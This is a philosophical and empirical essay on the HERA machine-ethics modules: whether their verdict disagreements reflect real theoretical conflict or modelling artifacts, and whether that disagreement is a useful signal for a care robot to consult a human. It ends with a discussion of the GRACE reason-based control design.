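The clearest conflict in HERA's table is over the lie, which the utilitarian module permits and the double effect module forbids. The table shows that neither verdict satisfies the rule.

A defender of double effect could still forbid the lie under the condition on the act itself, by holding that lying is always wrong. A utilitarian who thinks the lie does more good than harm would then have a genuine disagreement with that defender about lying, rather than about double effect. Double effect doesn't specify which acts are wrong in themselves, so its defenders have to get that list from another part of ethics, much as utilitarians have to get the values of outcomes from a theory of the good.

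The Pareto module's verdict on refraining has a different fault. HERA's "Pareto-inspired" module permits refraining because it treats Mr. Smith's belief and his health as separate interests that can't be traded off, although both belong to him. Economists usually apply the Pareto principle to people, under which one outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Mr. Smith is the only person in the model, so if his health matters more to him than avoiding the false belief, the lie is the better outcome and the principle rules out refraining.

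#### Refraining in the switch case

Utilitarianism forbids the bystander to leave the switch alone. Reading double effect's N/A as P would produce a disagreement, but the traditional conditions cover only when someone may perform an act that has a bad effect. They include no duty to rescue, so they give no basis for condemning the bystander for failing to save the five. A programmer who wants a double effect row to disagree with utilitarianism about refraining has to add a theory of when people must help others.

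The Pareto module does permit refraining. Its difference from utilitarianism meets the first four requirements but may not meet the fifth, because it is unclear whose theory the module represents. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) describes a view he calls Paretian utilitarianism, on which an act is wrong if some alternative is Pareto-superior to it and right otherwise. Someone might hold this view because they think one person's gain can't be compared with another's loss. Brown knows of nobody who has explicitly proposed it, though he thinks it is close to views found among economists. Anyone who accepted it would genuinely disagree with utilitarians about the switch.

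#### The agreement in the boat case

Utilitarianism and double effect both permit throwing the biggest man overboard, but only the utilitarian verdict passes the rule. The double effect verdict changes to F if the model uses a single variable for being thrown out and drowning, and the doctrine doesn't settle whether those events are close enough to merge. The agreement is therefore an artifact of how the case is modeled, even though some defenders of double effect might accept it.

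Another doctrine supports the published verdict more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics describes theories that focus on what agents cause. Some supporters of these theories distinguish causing a death from accelerating one that was about to happen anyway. On this view, if a falling climber is about to drag a rescuer down too, the rescuer may cut the rope. The biggest man on the boat is like the climber, since he will drown with the ship if he stays aboard. A module that encoded this distinction would genuinely agree with utilitarianism about the boat. HERA's but-for test partly captures the distinction, but the row is labelled "double effect".

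### The footbridge case

The footbridge case, which is not in HERA's published table, is a better candidate for a genuine disagreement than the lie. Its numbers are less contentious because it sets one life against five, and the harm is grave. The utilitarian module permits pushing the man and forbids standing by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the same verdict to consequentialism if the deaths and rescues are the only relevant consequences.

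The double effect module forbids the push if one variable represents both the collision and the death, and permits it if the model uses a separate variable for each. The theory settles which model to use, because the doctrine's defenders would reject the excuse that the agent wanted only the collision. The F therefore reflects traditional double effect, and the P is an artifact of the two-variable model. The disagreement with act utilitarianism is real and comes from a specific clause of double effect, the ban on harm as a means. A table built from the two-variable model would hide this disagreement.

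Quinn's revision could permit the push if the benefit were large enough, so a reader who wants to account for that version should describe the conflict as between act utilitarianism and an absolute ban on harmful means.

The Kantian module also forbids the push under both readings of the humanity formula, as long as the modeller records that the collision affects the man. This disagreement with utilitarianism belongs to the humanity formula rather than to Kant's ethics as a whole, because a universal-law module may permit the push.

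HERA's Pareto module permits both pushing and standing by, for the same reason that it permits both options in the switch case.

### Which properties count and how they weigh

To meet the fifth requirement, a reader has to know what kind of clause to look for. Dietrich and List represent a moral theory using two components. The first specifies which properties of an option matter in a given context, and the second, a weighing relation, specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative.

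Dietrich and List don't discuss HERA, but its modules fit their framework. The utilitarian and Pareto modules both count good and bad consequences, but they weigh them differently, because only the utilitarian module makes trade-offs between them. To decide whether their disagreement about the switch belongs to the theories, a reader should look for a passage on whether one person's gain can compensate for another's loss.

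The double effect module counts different properties, namely failures of its five conditions. It can use the weighing relation from Dietrich and List's example of a strict deontological theory, in which only an option with no violations outweighs anything. If every option has a violation, none is permissible. The Kantian module can use the same relation with a different property, treating someone merely as a means, so its disagreements with double effect are about which facts matter.

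Two theories can also agree on both components and still differ in how they turn the comparison into a permission. In the switch case, neither option outweighs the other under the Pareto module's relation. Dietrich and List's main rule would permit neither option, because neither weighs at least as much as its alternative. Another rule, in their appendix, permits any option that nothing strictly outweighs, so it permits both. HERA uses this second rule. A programmer who chose the first would change both verdicts from P to F without changing what matters or how it is weighed.

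#### When a table can't distinguish two theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing* gives an example of two theories that reach the same verdicts for different reasons. One permits all and only the acts that maximise pleasure minus pain, because those acts have the best outcomes. The other permits the same acts because God wills people to maximise pleasure minus pain. Their rows in a table would match whatever cases the modeller added.

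Dietrich and List report that the philosopher James Dreier sees little at stake in choosing between such theories. They disagree because they think an accurate representation should include a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts. Dreier's position may be good enough for a robot that only has to act. But HERA's robot IMMANUEL also explains its judgments, for instance by telling people they may not lie because the lie would use a bad means. If the theory forbids lying for some other reason, that explanation is wrong even though the verdict is right.

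### Recasting rival theories as consequentialism

Some philosophers think a consequentialist can reproduce the verdicts of almost any rival theory, which they call consequentializing the theory. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this is possible for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. The consequentialist takes whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the rival theory and uses it to rank outcomes. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, the consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a promise below those in which the agent doesn't.

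The method removes the two modules' disagreement about pushing the man in the footbridge case. Pushing him has a utilitarian total of 4, and standing by has −4. Suppose the modeller adds a consequence, "someone dies as a means", with utility −9 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Pushing now totals −5, which is lower than −4, so the utilitarian module forbids it. In the switch case, nobody dies as a means, so the module still requires throwing the switch.

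Even so, some disagreements between them are not artifacts of the numbers, because the third requirement allows only numbers that defenders of the theory could accept. A classic utilitarian cannot accept a penalty for harming someone as a means, since it has nothing to do with pleasure or pain, but a pluralist consequentialist can. The footbridge disagreement therefore belongs to classic utilitarianism and double effect, and labelling the row "consequentialism" would be too broad.

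In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore objects to the textbook division of ethics into deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics as mutually exclusive theories. If he is right, two rows labelled "deontology" and "consequentialism" might not represent competing theories.

#### Brown's limits

Brown argues that some theories cannot be recast in this way. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds and that an act is right when no available alternative leads to a higher-ranked world. He proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

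- Agent neutrality: the permissible options don't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the second is never right in any choice that includes the first.

HERA's double effect module forbids both acts in the cake-or-death model where cakes and deaths are bad, so it violates the condition on dilemmas. No set of utilities can make the utilitarian module forbid both.

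Brown shows that Paretian utilitarianism breaks dominance, and HERA's Pareto module does too. Suppose two people are on the sidetrack, and a bystander can throw the switch in silence, throw it and shout a warning that lets one of them escape, or refrain. The module permits refraining and throwing with a warning, but forbids throwing in silence because it kills one more person than throwing with a warning, with no benefit in return. If the bystander has lost his voice and can't shout a warning, the module permits both remaining options. This breaks dominance because refraining is available and permitted in both cases, yet throwing in silence changes from forbidden to permitted. To match these verdicts, a utilitarian module would have to score throwing in silence below refraining in the first case and equal to it in the second.

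Agent neutrality is a problem for the penalty on killing as a means. Dietrich and List discuss a case by Bernard Williams in which an army captain is about to kill ten people and offers to spare nine if Jim kills one. A penalty on every killing, whoever commits it, favours accepting the offer, because one killing is better than ten. Under a theory that strictly forbids Jim to kill, he must decline. A modeller can reproduce this by penalising only Jim's own killing, but a model of the captain's choice would then have to penalise the captain's killing. Portmore and others accept rankings that vary with the agent. Brown replies that such theories give each agent a different thing to maximise, so there is no single good for everyone to promote.

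*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that even standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be consequentialized. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* puts more weight on whether philosophers should recast theories this way even when they can. For someone reading a verdict table, that depends on the purpose. Recasting may be convenient for programming a set of verdicts, but it replaces the original theory's reasons, so the new module can't be used to test what that theory implies.

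### Parfit's convergence claim

Derek Parfit makes a more ambitious claim in *On What Matters* (2011). As Dietrich and List describe it, he argues that his preferred versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism recommend essentially the same things. He compares their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Dietrich and List accept that theories can converge in this way, without endorsing his example.

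Whether the theories converge in Parfit's argument depends on which versions are used. His Kantian theory tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. He argues that these are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, so his consequentialism is a theory about rules. Scanlon's contractualism forbids acts that break principles nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit asks Scanlon to drop the restriction that people may object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, so that contractualism converges with the other theories.

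Several critics replied in the same work. Susan Wolf argued that the three traditions respond to different values, which can conflict, so the traditions may not converge on a single theory. Barbara Herman argued that Parfit's method doesn't fit Kant's, since Parfit relies on the value of outcomes in a way that Kant does not. Allen Wood objected to using trolley cases as evidence about moral principles. Herman's objection is the most relevant to verdict tables, because if a theory reaches agreement by giving up its own account of value, readers can no longer learn from its verdicts what the original theory implies.

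Even if Parfit is right, the footbridge disagreement remains, because HERA's utilitarian module evaluates individual acts and its double effect module represents a doctrine outside his three theories. A programmer could build modules for his preferred versions of those theories, and their agreement would be genuine. But the agreement would be only among those versions, and wouldn't turn earlier disagreements between act utilitarians and Kantians into artifacts.

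### Disagreement within a tradition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides agent-centred deontology, which focuses on the agent's own conduct, into three kinds. One forbids intending certain evils, another forbids causing them, and the third forbids causing them intentionally. Their verdicts can differ on someone who tries to kill with a gun he doesn't know is unloaded, because he intends a death but doesn't cause one.

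HERA can't represent the first kind properly. Firing an unloaded gun has no influence on the victim's death, so HERA's restriction on intentions prevents the modeller from listing the death as intended. A programmer who wanted a module for intention-centred deontology would have to remove that restriction.

Consequentialists also disagree among themselves. One view described in the encyclopedia includes a duty not to make the world worse but no duty to make it better. It forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, since there is no duty to save the five to counterbalance the duty not to kill him. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that a consistent consequentialist can justify this restriction, but the view is still a reason not to assume that all consequentialists would agree with the utilitarian module's verdicts.

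Satisficing consequentialists require only a good enough outcome. In Brown's example, an option is permissible if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. With HERA's published utilities, this version still forbids refraining in the switch case, because −4 is far below 0.8 × 4. With four people on the sidetrack, however, the verdict depends on where the modeller puts zero. On the published scale, throwing scores 1 and refraining −1, so refraining is forbidden. If deaths score 0 and each survival scores 1, the totals are 5 and 4, and refraining is permissible because 4 is 0.8 × 5. The zero point makes no difference to a module that maximises utility, so each version of consequentialism needs its own range of defensible numbers.

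### What a module stands for

A module represents a theory in a given case if the theory's main versions agree on the verdict and the module's formula reaches that verdict for a reason they share. HERA's utilitarian module represents classic utilitarianism in the boat case but not in the lying case, where the verdict depends on the numbers the modeller chose. A module's label in a table can therefore be accurate for some cases and not for others.

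Other modules each represent one author's version of a theory. Singh's program follows Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, and a module with Quinn's rule would represent Quinn's version. Lindner and Bentzen's humanity module represents their own interpretation, since they say they are not trying to get Kant right. A disagreement between such a module and a utilitarian one can still be genuine, as long as the table names the version.

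No deontologist holds that an action is wrong because a modeller gave it a negative number, so HERA's deontology module represents neither a theory nor an author's version of one. Modules that combine parts of several theories can have a similar problem. McKinlay and colleagues report Stenseke's warning against picking features from ethical theories without considering how they fit into an agent's wider reasoning. For example, if Juno's Kantian smart home chooses differently from a purely utilitarian agent, the Kantian veto may explain the difference, but the choice itself is attributable to the combination that the programmers built.

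## Using disagreement as a sign that a case is hard

Lindner and colleagues hoped that agreement among HERA's modules would make an option more widely acceptable, and that a conflict would tell the robot to hesitate or ask a human. Artifacts threaten both uses, because they can create a conflict or hide one. (Results in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions and figures.)

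### When the signal is worth having

A robot that asks for help whenever its modules disagree benefits from doing so only if they disagree more often in hard cases than in easy ones. Suppose a care robot makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them hard, and its modules disagree in 40 of the hard cases and 95 (10%) of the easy ones. Only 40 of its 135 requests for help, about 30%, then concern a hard case. If encoding mistakes double the rate of disagreement in easy cases, the share falls to 17%. When hard cases are rare, disagreement is a reliable sign of one only if the modules seldom disagree in easy cases. Asking for help also requires someone who is available in time and can judge the case better than the robot.

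"Hard" can mean that people struggle to decide, that they disagree about the answer, or that the robot is likely to choose wrongly. A designer mostly cares about the robot choosing wrongly, but the experiments below measure how people decide and whether they agree.

"Disagree" also needs a definition. A robot could hesitate whenever its modules' permission sets differ, or only when the modules have no permitted option in common. In the switch case, the utilitarian module permits only throwing the switch, and the Pareto module permits both options. The robot would hesitate if it required identical sets, but would throw the switch if one shared option were enough. With only these two modules, a robot that needed just one shared option would never hesitate, since the Pareto module permits everything the utilitarian module permits. For the same reason, when both modules permit an option, their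 agreement doesn't provide two independent sources of support for it.

### The difficulty study

Kuhnert and colleagues tested whether people find a dilemma harder when the utilitarian and Pareto permission sets differ. The sets differ in the switch case and in the case of the pregnant woman and her triplets, but match in the boat and airplane cases, where the victims would die anyway. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the switch and pregnancy cases about equally difficult, and the boat and airplane cases easier.

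Sixty paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared pairs of dilemmas shown side by side. For each pair, they chose the dilemma with the harder decision, on the understanding that they should aim to save lives. They then used a slider to rate how much harder it was, from 0 ("hardly more difficult") to 100 ("extremely more difficult").

| Pair | Votes for the harder case | Mean slider rating from each group of voters |
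|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 and 30 | 72 and 60 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 | 58 and 51 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 and 16 | 50 and 44 |

The votes fit the prediction. The slider ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups of voters in any pair.

The trolley result is strong for a small study, since an even split in the population would produce a gap this large only about 4 times in 10,000. The pregnancy result is weaker. Kuhnert and colleagues report it as significant at the 0.05 level, but recalculating their exact two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.052, which is just above that threshold but barely changes the strength of the evidence.

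The pregnancy and trolley cases tied 30–30, but one could still be harder than the other. With only 60 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who find the pregnancy case harder runs from 38% to 62%. The upper end is close to the 63% who chose pregnancy over the boat, which Kuhnert and colleagues count as a real difference.

The slider ratings raise another doubt, because they were highest for the pair that was supposed to be equal. If the slider measured how much harder one case was than the other, many participants saw a large difference between pregnancy and trolley but disagreed about which was harder, and the tie came from opposite opinions cancelling out. But Kuhnert and colleagues also describe the ratings as the difficulty of deciding in the chosen case, so it isn't clear how participants understood the scale.

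In the reported comparisons, the two modules agree only on the boat dilemma. Kuhnert and colleagues modelled the hijacked airplane but report no comparison with it, so something else about the boat story could explain why people found it easier. If people found it easier because the victim was doomed anyway, a robot could check directly whether anyone would die who would otherwise live, without running two ethical theories.

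The prediction also depends on the encoding. If the encoding uses separate variables for the big man's two possible deaths, the Pareto module permits both options, so the model predicts that the boat case is hard too.

Kuhnert and colleagues called their results preliminary and asked for a replication with balanced materials and a larger sample. A later conference abstract, *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), describes the same experiment and adds no data.

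#### The claim about "exactly those cases"

In the HERA paper, Lindner and colleagues cite this study much more confidently, writing that it showed that the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree in "exactly those cases that are rated morally difficult by human subjects". The study can't support that claim because it ranked three dilemmas against each other, and a dilemma can be harder than the boat case without being hard. It also did not include HERA's own lying case, where the two modules also differ.

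"Exactly" also implies that the modules never disagree about an easy case and never agree about a hard one. Suppose a robot can pull a drowning child out of a pond only by ruining a neighbour's coat. The child's survival is worth 100 and her death −100, while keeping the coat intact is worth 1 and ruining it −1. The utilitarian module requires the rescue, because rescuing her totals 99 and leaving her totals −99. The Pareto module permits the robot to leave her in the pond, because the rescue would make the neighbour worse off. The modules therefore disagree about a decision that hardly anyone would find difficult.

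Suppose a parent in a flood can save either of two children but not both. If the children's lives count equally, both modules permit saving either child and forbid letting both die. Their permission sets are identical, even though most parents would find the choice unbearable.

The utilitarian and Pareto modules disagree when an option has a lower total than some alternative but no alternative dominates it. This happens in many ordinary trade-offs, even very lopsided ones, because an alternative can't dominate an option that has any advantage over it.

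### Conversations with IMMANUEL

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), the Freiburg group also had people discuss dilemmas with the robot IMMANUEL. The robot asked participants whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. It first signalled that it was uncertain, then disagreed with the participant's view, and finally asked for a justification. Participants who tended more towards utilitarian judgments were initially more certain of their view than those who tended more towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation.

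That suggests talking with a hesitant robot can affect how sure people are. But the robot also contradicted them and asked for reasons, so we can't attribute the change to its uncertainty alone. Both utilitarian and deontological participants argued for and against lying, so a person's general leaning was a poor predictor of which side they would take. This is a problem for a robot designed to anticipate human disagreement by running one module per theory.

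In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) presented four dilemmas to 30 students. The robot IMMANUEL described situations that its robot "colleagues" had faced and asked what they should have done. It then revealed what the colleague did, and the students rated how much blame the colleague deserved. An experimenter secretly controlled IMMANUEL, which used pre-recorded speech, so the study tested people's reactions and not HERA's modules.

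The dilemmas included the lie to Mr. Smith and a trolley case in a coal mine, with four miners on one side and one on the other. In the childcare case, a robot could let a child watch a film that a parent had forbidden. In the shopping case, a cashier gave a robot €10 too much change. The robot could return the money or donate it to an orphanage, in which case the cashier would have to cover the loss.

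| Dilemma | Students preferring each option | Median blame for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | lie 16, don't lie 14 | 35 and 10 |
| Coal mine | save four 24, save one 6 | 30 and 50 |
| Childcare | allow film 2, forbid it 28 | 80 and 0 |
| Shopping | donate 3, return money 27 | 70 and 0 |

The differences in blame were significant for childcare and shopping. The difference for lying was not significant after Wächter and Lindner corrected for multiple comparisons.

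These results allow a rough check on HERA's two reasons for combining modules. In each of the four dilemmas, each option has an advantage that the other lacks, so in a natural model the Pareto module would always permit both. The utilitarian module would permit only one, unless their total utilities tied. A robot that hesitated whenever the modules permitted different sets of options would therefore hesitate over both the forbidden film, about which 28 of 30 students agreed, and the lie, which split them almost evenly.

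Agreement among modules is also a poor sign that people will accept an act. Wächter and Lindner think a utilitarian robot would allow the film and donate the money. The Pareto module would also permit both acts, yet students blamed these two acts most.

The results are more encouraging if the reasoner hesitates only when the modules have no option in common. In HERA's published table, the modules share an option in the switch case but not in the lying case, and the students were much more divided about lying than about the coal mine. But these are only two cases, and the conflict over lying depends on how the modeller represents the false belief.

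#### The cost of sounding unsure

Stellmach and Lindner (2018), in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video of a robot that sounded either certain or uncertain as it explained a moral dilemma and its decision. Participants who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more for the same decision, but its uncertainty had less effect on whether they thought the act was wrong. A second experiment, in the 2019 journal version, suggested that people blamed the uncertain robot more because it seemed more humanlike.

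Designing a robot to be honest about a conflict might therefore have a drawback. But the robot in these videos voiced doubt and still recommended a decision. People might react differently to a robot that stops and lets someone else decide.

A robot could also use a conflict as a reason to look for another option. In five of their arguments about Mr. Smith, the students suggested finding a different way to motivate him. In *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues propose a planning procedure that generates "creative" responses instead of choosing between the answers that ethical principles give.

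### False alarms and missed alarms

Ethical theory modules can disagree even when a case isn't hard. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), it is nearly Christmas and a mother hasn't wrapped her presents. Her smart home can switch on a video game to keep her child quiet, switch it on and remind her about the presents, or do nothing. The utilitarian module chooses the game alone, since the mother will then watch her favourite programme. The Kantian module chooses the game with the reminder, because the presents benefit the child. The double effect module chooses to do nothing, because the game is bad for the child. Bentzen and colleagues describe this as ethical uncertainty and suggest bringing in a human or letting one theory override the others.

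Most of this conflict comes from modelling choices. The utilitarian choice depends on the stipulation that watching television is worth more than wrapping presents. The double effect choice depends on HERA's ban on using even minor harms as a means. If the modeller swapped the two values and limited the ban to grave harms, all three modules could permit the game with the reminder.

One unnecessary question about a video game does little harm, but a family that gets such questions every evening may start answering without thinking, even when a question matters. Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. In the smart home example where the system would not evacuate the residents, the utilitarian and double effect modules disagreed because the lights used electricity. A robot that treated this disagreement as a sign of a hard moral case would ask for advice during a fire.

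The boat case shows the opposite failure. All three of HERA's modules permit throwing the biggest man into the sea, so a robot that consulted people only when its modules disagreed would do it without asking anyone. The double effect verdict depends on the choice of variables, so the agreement is an artifact of how the case was modeled. Some people also found the case relatively hard. Of Kuhnert and colleagues' 60 participants, 22 found it harder than the pregnancy case and 16 harder than the trolley case.

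Missed alarms are more difficult to notice, because nobody reviews a decision that the robot never raised. They also tend to be worse when the act can't be undone. To take this into account, a designer could compare the expected loss from acting alone with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the robot's choice is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the person would give the right answer, asking is worthwhile when

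pL > c.

If a mistake about the video game costs twice as much as a question, the robot should ask only when p is above 50%. If throwing a man overboard by mistake costs 1,000 times as much as a question, it should ask whenever p is above 0.1%. Agreement among modules might lower p, but agreement that depends on one choice of variables can't justify an estimate that low. (On a sinking boat, waiting could itself cost lives, which would raise c.)

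Disagreement alone is therefore a poor trigger, because it is evidence about p but not about the stakes. A designer could improve that evidence by running each module on several acceptable encodings and having the robot ask when a verdict changes. This would catch the boat case, but someone would have to decide beforehand which encodings are acceptable.

### Replacing theories with reasons

The students gave 22 different arguments about the lie to Mr. Smith. Some fit HERA's modules, such as the lie's usefulness (mentioned nine times), but others don't, such as his responsibility for his own health (seven) and his trust in the robot (five). The 2017 experiment had also produced a wide range of arguments, and *Discussions about lying with an ethical reasoning robot* concludes that social robots need "more fine-grained representations of moral reasons".

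*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design built from such reasons. GRACE is a control system around an AI agent, with three parts. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses an action that serves the agent's goals, and a guard blocks the action if it isn't of a permitted kind. The moral module contains rules that link facts to the actions they favour, and priorities between some of those rules, but no utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. A "moral advisor", who could be a user or an expert committee, corrects the system by saying what it should have done and why.

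Their example is an AI therapist, which they do not recommend deploying. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Only the privacy rule applies, and it protects his location, so the system does nothing. The advisor objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule requiring such reports, which outranks the privacy rule.

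The patient then sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule supports reporting the risk, the older one supports respecting his wish, and neither has priority. HERA's designers would want a robot to hesitate here. But GRACE, as Jahn and colleagues describe it, treats both actions as permissible and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which may consider the real risk, the chance of a successful intervention and its own goals. The example includes no step that refers the conflict to a person first, and although the advisor can correct the result later, that may be too late for a patient in danger.

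A designer could add that step, and GRACE would then give the person a better question than a table of theories does. HERA can report that the utilitarian module permits an act, that the double effect module forbids it, and which condition failed. The person would then have to choose between two theories or guess whether the model was wrong. GRACE could report that the risk of self-harm is a reason to call for help, that the patient's wish is a reason to stay out, and that it has no priority between them. A therapist can decide which reason takes priority without a view on utilitarianism, and the system can keep the answer for the next case.

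Artifacts remain a problem even when the system uses reasons. In the therapist example, the system missed a conflict after the first message because nobody had written the rule about harm. The system can also raise false alarms, since two unranked rules may conflict either because the case is hard or because nobody has given the system a fact that every therapist knows. Jahn and colleagues report proof-of-concept implementations for reinforcement learning and language models, and they plan to test a full version with human overseers.
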